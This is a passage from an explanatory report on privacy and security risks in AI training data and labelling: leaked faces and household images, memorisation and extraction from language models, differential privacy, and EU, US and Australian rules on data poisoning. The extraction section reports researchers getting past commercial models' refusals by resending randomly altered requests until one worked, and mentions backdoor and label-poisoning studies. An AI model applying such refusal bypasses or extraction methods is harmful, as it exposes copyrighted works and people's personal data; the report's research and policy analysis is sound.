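To protect people's faces, CommonPool's curators ran a face detector called SCRFD on every image and published the positions it found. The download software blurs those areas by default, but a user can turn the blurring off or use the published positions to extract the faces.

To find what SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. The researchers checked these by hand and found 854 with real human faces, 357 with drawings and 234 with no face at all. For the whole dataset, that gives:

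(854 / 100,000) × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

The range is 100 to 119 million. This is also a low estimate, since it leaves out faces that both detectors missed.

The faces SCRFD missed were smaller and darker on average than the ones it found. Most covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a child under 13.

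A blurred photograph can still identify someone through its metadata, the hidden details a camera saves with a picture. About 102,000 images in the small version had location tags. The researchers re-examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which suggests that about 29,000 images in the small version alone contain them.

People who find their data in a dataset like this have little power to get it removed. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for the records to be removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

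### Household photographs from robot vacuums

Besides images scraped from the public web, annotators see material that its subjects never published. In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in photographs that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken inside people's homes. They shared at least 15 of the images, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet, in online groups where they talked about work. According to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), the labelling company was Scale AI and the groups were on Facebook and Discord.

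MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that testers had agreed to let iRobot use their video and images for machine learning. The company had promised to vet its suppliers and bind them to confidentiality. But none of the agreements that testers shared with the magazine explained that people would view and label the images. One tester had expected humans to review only the exceptions.

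iRobot replied that the people in the images were paid data collectors and employees, not customers, and that all had signed consent agreements. It also said that tests which collected images for annotation had their own specific terms. Its chief executive defended the collection of such images as necessary for training the robots. The company ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the photographs.

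The screenshots are solid evidence that these 15 images leaked, but nobody knows how many others did. The consent forms also had an obvious gap, since one person signed for everyone who lived in or visited the home.

### Chatbot conversations and smart glasses

Chatbot users often volunteer personal details. The contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot told Business Insider that they saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). They also saw selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

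According to Fortune China (2025), Meta replied that it limits what contractors see and instructs them how to handle personal information. It also said that its published privacy policy and AI terms allow contractors on projects that personalise the chatbot to see certain personal details, though a user who typed in a phone number may never have read those documents. The account comes from four contractors, which is enough to show that reviewers saw such details but not how often.

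Smart glasses expose other people as well as the user. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi, employed by a contractor called Sama, were labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The workers said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank details. Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers* reports that, according to the workers, automatic blurring often failed.

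Meta advertised the glasses as designed "with your privacy in mind". The Decoder contrasted this with the terms of service, which say that the AI assistant automatically processes speech, text, images and sometimes video, and that Meta may share that data with third parties. Users cannot turn this processing off. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. Both accounts could be right, because the assistant must process an image to answer a question about it, but keeping the image for training is a separate choice. However, one worker doubted that the people in the videos knew they were recording, and consent to share data means little if the owner does not know the camera is on.

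According to Kanchwala (2026), Meta said that people may review users' interactions with the glasses, but did not directly address how such intimate footage had reached annotators. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the newspapers' report. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that 1,108 workers received six days' notice. Ending the contract ended those workers' access to the footage, but it did not change what the glasses record. It may also discourage other annotators from speaking to journalists.

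Bystanders have even less say than users. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a US lawsuit over the glasses now also covers people who never bought them but were filmed.

### What can someone recover from a trained model?

A model has memorised an item if someone can tell from the model whether it trained on that item. For language models, the usual evidence is training-data extraction, or prompting the model until it reproduces the original text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if it writes the remaining 50 exactly.

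Membership inference is a weaker attack in which someone who already has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. But if a clinic trains a model on the notes of its HIV patients, anyone who learns that a person's notes were in the training data also learns the diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that Shokri and colleagues introduced the attack by training "shadow" models with and without a given record and comparing their outputs.

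Ahmed and colleagues tested extraction on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word |
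|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show that safeguards on commercial products did not reliably stop extraction in 2025. A famous novel is about the easiest text to recover, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. Most of the team's experiments with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A private person's address is probably harder to recover than a famous novel, because it appears in fewer places.

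Tests for personal data are more reassuring. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the memorised text that Gemma 3 models produced, whereas the first *Gemma* report (2024) had found some potentially personal data. The newer result means only that any leakage was below what the test could detect. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for real email addresses and phone numbers in the output of models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. Extraction increased with model size and with repetition in the training data.

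### Why do models memorise repeated items?

Training adjusts a model's parameters a little after each batch so that the model predicts the text in that batch better. A phone number that appears once causes one small adjustment, which later batches partly undo. If the number appears 64 times, training makes 64 adjustments in the same direction. A phone number follows no general rule, so the model can only predict it by storing it.

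*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding texts to the training data of language models a controlled number of times. The texts included invented biographies, with details such as a birthday, a university and an email address. The researchers then tried four membership inference attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The next table shows the best AUROC for each number of copies; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

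| Copies in the training data | Invented biographies | Passages from little-known books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one copy of a person's details, an attacker could do little better than guess, but with 64 copies the attacker could be certain. More copies also made extraction easier. With 16 copies, an attacker who already knew most of a person's details could extract the missing one almost every time from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. Rewording the copies did not prevent the leak, because the model learned the facts as well as the wording.

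The same number of copies left a weaker trace when the researchers trained on five times as much text. Souly and colleagues' backdoors did not weaken, perhaps because ordinary text rarely contains a trigger. It does contain many other people's birthdays and universities, which may interfere with what the model has stored about one person.

Memorisation also depended on when the biographies appeared in training. A smaller model given them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while one given them in the last quarter memorised more than usual. This puts people in labelled data at greater risk, since developers often use such data for fine-tuning, which comes last. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, reports that membership inference on pretraining data does no better than guessing in rigorous tests, but is much more effective against fine-tuned models.

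Removing duplicates may also help less during fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether a fine-tuned model memorised it.

### Collecting less and redacting the rest

The most dependable protection is to leave personal data out, which privacy specialists call minimisation. Sally can point her cameras at only the gears, crop out any hands and name badges, and delete the location tags. Annotators then have no worker's face to share, nor can a model memorise one. Minimisation is much harder for a chatbot or a pair of glasses, because the developer does not control what users type or film.

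Deleting the data after training is a poor substitute. Wei and colleagues tried three "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model to make it forget chosen texts. All three also damaged the model's knowledge of similar texts that it was supposed to keep.

If personal data has to be in the collection, software can redact it before annotators see it. CommonPool's curators tested two face detectors and found that SCRFD missed about 9.5% of faces and Rekognition about 6.2%. The miss rate can be higher for particular groups of images. Hong and colleagues found 139 images that showed a face and gave a named person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and SCRFD had detected no face in 20 of them (14%).

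Video makes this worse, because an annotator needs only one clear frame to recognise someone. Suppose a detector misses 9.5% of faces, and a person is in view for 30 frames, about one second. If each miss were independent, the chance of at least one unblurred frame would be:

1 − 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

The true figure is probably lower, because misses tend to cluster in dark or blurry stretches. Software that tracks a face from frame to frame can also fill in some of the missed frames.

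Blurring faces has little effect on a model's performance when the task doesn't depend on them. The curators found that models trained on blurred images did about as well as models trained on the originals. Text is harder to redact. Presidio recognises standard formats such as card numbers. Hong and colleagues warn that such tools miss personal details in less predictable wording, though they did not measure how many. They also cite research suggesting that a model may memorise more of the personal information that remains after some is removed, so partial redaction can shift the risk to other people.

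Developers can also have annotators work on site, on computers that cannot send files out. This should make leaks like the Roomba one less likely, because annotators could not post screenshots from these computers and a supervisor could forbid phones in the room. But the annotators would still see all the data, and the developer would lose much of the cheap, flexible workforce that suppliers offer. On-site work therefore suits a small set of medical scans better than millions of chatbot conversations. None of the incidents above tested on-site work, so the case for it rests on common sense.

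### Differential privacy for the whole item

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a trained model about a single item in its training data. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one item, and A is a training method that includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less any one item can affect the result. δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including someone's photograph can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. The guarantee is weaker for a person who appears in many items.

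*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model trained this way from the start. Its developers detected no memorisation, but acknowledge that it is less capable than models trained without privacy. Private training can also greatly reduce the accuracy of image classifiers. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that the standard private training method reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, compared with more than 95% for the same network without privacy. A newer method in that paper reached 83.0%, but with a weaker guarantee.

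### Randomising only the labels

Sometimes only the label is sensitive. Suppose Sally's company wants to predict health problems from people's jobs. It already knows everyone's job, but the labels are the workers' private answers to a health question with ten options. Label differential privacy uses the same definition as before, except that D and D′ differ only in one item's label.

Randomised response, a technique originally designed for surveys, can provide this. Software keeps each true label with the probability

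e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

where K is the number of classes, and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. With ten classes and ε = 3, e^ε is about 20.1, so the chance of keeping the true label is:

20.1 / (20.1 + 9) ≈ 0.69, or 69%

Each of the nine wrong labels has a chance of about 3.4%, so the true label is 20.1 times as likely as any particular wrong one. This ratio equals e^ε, the maximum that the definition allows.

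If a thief steals the randomised answers and reads "back pain" next to a worker's name, the worker can plausibly deny it, because 31% of answers are false. This protection is fairly modest. If all ten answers were equally common, the thief's confidence in that answer would still rise from 10% to 69%, compared with 23% at ε = 1. The model trains only on the randomised answers, so it cannot reveal more about any one answer than they do.

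Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, measured what this costs in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

| ε | True labels kept, 10 classes | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True labels kept, 100 classes | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 60.0% | 3% | not given |
| 2 | 45% | 82.4% | 7% | not given |
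| 3 | 69% | 89.9% | 17% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 86% | 92.6% | 36% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 97% | 73.6% |
| No privacy | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 76.4% |

With ten classes and ε = 3, nearly a third of the labels are wrong, but accuracy falls by only five points. The errors are spread evenly over the other classes, so the true label remains the most common one, as in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment with random labels. With 100 classes, the same ε is almost useless because there are many more wrong labels to choose from.

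Ghazi and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by training in two stages. They randomised the first part of the labels as usual and trained a model on them. For each remaining item, they used that model to pick the most probable classes, and the software chose the randomised label only from those. If the model narrows ten classes to three and the true label is one of them, the chance of keeping the true label at ε = 3 rises from 69% to 91%. Accuracy at ε = 3 rose to 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 28.7% on CIFAR-100.

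Randomising labels protects privacy less when several annotators label the same item, which is a usual quality check. Suppose five annotators all give the correct label, and software randomises each answer separately with ε = 3. Each stored answer has a 69% chance of being correct, but there is about an 82% chance that at least three of the five are correct, so anyone who sees all five can work out the true label more reliably than from one. Sally should take the majority vote on the original answers, randomise the result once and then delete the originals.

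The method also assumes that nobody can work out the label from the item itself. This is reasonable for a health question or a film rating but makes little sense for a photograph of a cracked gear, since anyone with the photograph can see the crack.

Ghazi and colleagues warn that their method does not protect the inputs. An annotator has to look at an image or read a message before there is a label to randomise, so the method would not have protected the woman in the Roomba photograph.

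## What do laws and official guidance ask of those who collect and label data?

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning from December 2027. European data protection law already applies, but only to data about identifiable people. The most detailed advice on protecting training data comes from security agencies in the United States and allied countries, and it is voluntary.

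### The AI Act on data quality and poisoning

Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act apply to two groups of high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists the first group, which a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second group is AI built into products already regulated by the other EU laws listed in Annex I.

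A model that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. Sally's model sorts gears inside a factory, so it probably would not be, unless it also served as a safety component in a regulated product. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate rules since August 2025. Articles 10 and 15 therefore do not cover much of the web scraping and chatbot training that researchers have attacked, unless the finished model becomes part of a high-risk system.

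Article 10 is about data quality. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires suitable "data governance and management practices" that cover how the developer collected the data, where it came from, and how people prepared it, including by annotation and labelling. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A non-binding summary on the same page omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the standard look stricter than it is.

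Checking for errors only partly protects against an attacker. A clean-label attack could pass the check, and FLIP needs no more wrong labels than honest workers could easily produce by mistake.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components used in training. Another sentence requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover a bribed annotator, who has authorised access. The requirement about attacks on training data has no such limit, so it probably covers annotators too, but no court has ruled on the point.

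Both articles also mention feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Interactive labelling is one such loop. But Article 15 covers only systems that keep learning after release, and both articles address loops that spread bias, not loops that someone exploits on purpose.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed these duties. The new dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

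| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that the Omnibus reduced the burden for AI used as a safety component in some of the regulated products.

### What data protection law means for scraping

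The GDPR covers names, pictures, contact details and anything else that someone could reasonably link to a person. It does not cover Sally's photographs if they show only gears. If her model is also outside the high-risk groups, neither law requires her to protect it from poisoning.

The fullest advice for people who scrape the web is in the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The Board, which coordinates national regulators, accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

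Under the draft, a company that decides why and how to collect personal data is a controller and has most of the duties. A firm that scrapes on the company's documented instructions is usually a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf. If a developer buys a dataset that another company has already scraped, each is responsible under the GDPR for its own use of the data.

A controller also needs a legal basis. Consent is rarely practical, since a scraper has no direct relationship with the people in the data. The EDPB adds that a website without a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may visit, has not given consent on anyone's behalf. Most private developers rely on "legitimate interest" instead, which has three conditions:

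1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The developer must need the personal data, with no equally effective and less intrusive alternative.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

The CVs that Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool show how this might work. Building an image model may well be a legitimate interest, but the developer would struggle to explain why home addresses and criminal records are necessary for it. The applicants also had little reason to expect their CVs to be used this way.

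The EDPB recommends choosing precise collection criteria, leaving out sites used mainly by children, and filtering out data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. It also recommends using reliable sources, timestamping each item and spot-checking random samples. These last steps are meant to keep personal data accurate, but they could also help reveal tampering.

Developers who hold people's data must normally tell them so, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB gives two examples. A developer that collects 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers, from perhaps millions of people, can publish a notice on its website. A developer that collects recent posts from 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, should contact each of them.

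The public notice should describe the sources, and the EDPB considers it good practice to include a searchable list of the domains and web addresses. People could then check whether a developer had scraped a page about them. But an attacker could also search the list for expired domains and buy them before the developer's next crawl. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the list after the crawl and checking who owns the old domains before the next one.

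France's regulator, CNIL, takes a similar view of the law. It explains in *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) that scraping is not prohibited in itself but needs safeguards, and that it has called for a specific law on scraping.

### When a contractor labels personal data

The GDPR also applies to labelling if the items or labels concern identifiable people. CNIL's *Annotating data* (2026) gives recommendations for applying it in practice. These are not binding, but according to CNIL's *AI how-to sheets*, a company that departs from them must be able to justify its choice.

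A supplier that builds a dataset to a client's specification is normally a processor, so the two need a contract that covers data protection. CNIL recommends that the client and supplier:

- use only labels that the model needs, and define them objectively
- give each annotator access only to the data they need
- measure how often annotators agree, and review random samples throughout the work
- log changes or keep earlier versions of the dataset
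- check that the labelling tool is secure, especially if it suggests labels

Those who collect data should tell the people in it that someone will annotate it. CNIL also recommends telling them who will do the work and why, and the notice must mention any transfer outside the EU. Such a notice would have addressed the main complaint of iRobot's testers, who did not know that people would view their images.

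People may also have rights over labels. If an annotator marks someone's voice recording with a name or a diagnosis, the speaker can usually ask to see the label or have it corrected or erased. A developer may find such requests hard to answer if it stores labels without a link to the original items. A label can also be more sensitive than the item it describes, as when an annotator adds a diagnosis to an ordinary blood result. CNIL recommends adding sensitive labels in-house, with encryption and more frequent checks.

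CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system’s development* (2026) covers the GDPR's security duty, which takes account of risk, cost and the current state of technology. CNIL recommends regularly checking data and annotations for poisoning. It also advises against file formats that make it easy to inject code, such as Python's pickle. The flaw in CVAT's trackers was that they loaded saved data unsafely.

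CNIL suggests using active learning to check the integrity of data, but an attacker can design items to influence what active learning selects. A developer who follows this suggestion should also check a random sample.

### Monitoring the annotators

Annotators have GDPR rights too, because a supplier's records of their work are personal data. A worker can ask what data the supplier collects about them, why, and who receives it. Le Bonniec (2024) argues in *Another Path for AI Regulation* that workers and unions should use these rights to challenge intrusive monitoring and to influence how regulators interpret the law.

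A supplier that relies on legitimate interest has to meet the same three conditions as a scraper. A log of who changed each label is fairly easy to justify because CNIL recommends one, but taking a screenshot every minute is harder to justify because the supplier would have to explain why a less intrusive check would not work. CNIL's annotation guidance does not settle whether such screenshots are justified. It deals mainly with the people in the data, and for annotators it only suggests that clients publish what their contracts guarantee on pay, working conditions and psychological support. The Outlier complaints may lead to a clearer answer.

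### Signed records and supplier checks

In the United States, the main guidance on securing training data is voluntary. People harmed by a breach can still sue under general law, as Mercor's contractors did.

The most practical document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies encourage organisations including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to use it (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

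Above all, the agencies recommend that developers keep a provenance record, which shows where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards. They want developers to keep this record in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. They also recommend that developers sign the original data and that anyone who later changes it sign the new version.

Suppose Sally's inspector signs each day's 200 labels. Software computes a hash of the labels and uses the inspector's secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the labels have not changed since. One common way to build the ledger is to include the previous day's hash in each new one:

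hash for day n = H(labels from day n, hash for day n − 1)

Here H is the hash function. If an intruder changes a label from last month, the hashes for that day and every later day change. The intruder would need the inspector's key to sign them all again, so a stolen login to the labelling tool would not be enough. But a bribed inspector can still sign a false label, because a signature shows only who approved it.

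The agencies also recommend the following:

- **Before download:** The publisher of a web dataset supplies hashes, and the developer checks them.
- **When buying data or models:** The developer asks for a formal certificate that the supplier knows of no compromised data.
- **Before training:** Software checks the database's certificate and stops the training run if the check fails.

The certificate is the weakest of these because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. It is still useful in a contract, since a supplier that knew of a problem and signed anyway would struggle to deny responsibility.

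The NSA and its partners suggest looking for agreement between sources when data is crawled from the open web, because such pages have no trusted original. A developer might use an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose rare material, such as pictures of an unusual gearbox. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data for now if they can't check it properly.

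Some of the agencies' advice already looks doubtful. They recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results, published later in 2025, suggest that this may do little to prevent a backdoor. The agencies also suggest that sudden changes in a model's performance indicate an attack and gradual ones indicate ordinary change in the data, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

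NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers and their suppliers common terms for describing attacks, so Sally could write a contract that requires checks for label flipping as well as accidental errors. But Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) point out in *FRAME* that guidelines like this leave system owners to decide which risks matter most. A small company may not have anyone who can do that.

### Australia's warning about human labelling

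In *Poison the Well* (2023), a policy paper from Australia's Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, Falk and Brown singled out human labelling as a cyber threat. They argued that someone could bribe or coerce low-paid annotators in countries such as Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela, or work through corrupt officials there. A foreign government might do this to make annotators label abusive material as harmless. Falk and Brown acknowledged there was no evidence of such an attack.

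Poisoning a dataset with false labels is a plausible threat, but later experiments suggest it is harder than implied by the cited claim that poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough. That figure comes from Carlini and colleagues' work on swapped web images, not false labels. FLIP needed about 1% of the labels, and Rando and Tramèr's attack on a chatbot needed about 5% of the conversations. An attacker would have to bribe many annotators or find one person with access to the whole dataset, who could work in any country.

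Falk and Brown recommended oversight of training data, rules compatible with those of other countries, and more research. They also proposed using Australia's Modern Slavery Act, under which companies with annual revenue of at least A$100 million must report on their supply chains. The Act could also require these companies to name the firms behind their AI systems. This would help clients find out who labels their data but would not show whether the labels were correct.

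### Which stages are barely covered?

| Stage | EU law | Voluntary guidance | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | GDPR for personal data; Articles 10 and 15 for high-risk systems | EDPB: collect less, use reliable sources. NSA: hashes and provenance records | Text planted on ordinary web pages |
| Supplier | GDPR duties on contracts and security | CNIL: limited access. NSA: certificates | Independent checks of the supplier's labels |
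| Annotator | Article 10 on errors; Article 15 on poisoning | CNIL: agreement measures, samples and logs. Falk and Brown: oversight of supply chains | Rare, deliberate lies |
| Labelling tool | GDPR duty on security | CNIL: check the tool. NSA: signed changes | A minimum standard for tools |
| Helper model | Possibly Article 15, if someone has poisoned the model | CNIL: closer checks on automatic labels. NSA: assurances about its training data | Hidden instructions, inherited traits and planted items that active learning selects |

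The helper model, which suggests labels to annotators, has the least protection. Article 15 mentions pre-trained components "used in training", but a developer could argue that this doesn't cover a model that only suggests labels. CNIL considers checks particularly important for automatic and semi-automatic labelling, but one of its usual checks, agreement between annotators, is weak evidence that a label is correct when they have all seen the same suggestion.

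Deliberate lies by annotators are the other large gap, because random samples and agreement measures mainly catch carelessness.

### Too vague, too costly or rightly flexible?

appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* criticises Article 15 because the Act does not clearly define those three terms. A developer can't easily tell how much protection is enough. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the article contains some proportionality, since the measures must suit the risks and circumstances. A hospital and a small software company could therefore take different precautions.

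Opinion is similarly divided on the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) says the EDPB acknowledges that developers may not know what they have collected and that the data can't easily be removed from a trained model, but complains that the requirements do not always reflect these limits. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* finds practical steps in the draft but considers its requirements still hard to meet. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, developers who filter data, offer opt-outs and limit memorisation are much more likely to pass the balancing test.

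The argument about cost comes partly from the lawmakers. In its proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission committed to applying the Act in a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly" way. Falk and Brown also cite research suggesting that securing language models against poisoning would make them perform worse. But they still called Article 10 "a pragmatic first step", even though the draft they described required data "free of errors and complete". No large dataset could meet that standard, and the final wording is more realistic.

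Flexible rules make the most sense for detecting poisoned data. The NSA and its partners consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering web data, and Dey and Islam's best audit caught almost none of the false labels chosen to evade it. A law requiring that audit would soon have been out of date. The case for flexibility is much weaker for access limits, change logs and signed copies of labels. These are well understood and fairly cheap, so regulators could require them without choosing between unproven methods.

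### Decisions so far

No regulator has enforced Articles 10 or 15 of the EU AI Act, because they do not apply yet. Le Bonniec describes one important decision on training data under the GDPR. On 31 March 2023, Italy's regulator temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing personal data through ChatGPT, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting data en masse to train the system. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after the regulator decided that OpenAI had met its demands.

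Enforcement also depends on which country's regulator leads a case, so developers may face different risks of a penalty even if their duties are the same across the EU. Ireland's regulator oversees many large US technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Le Bonniec cites a finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 67% of the Irish regulator's decisions in cross-border cases had been overruled by 2023.
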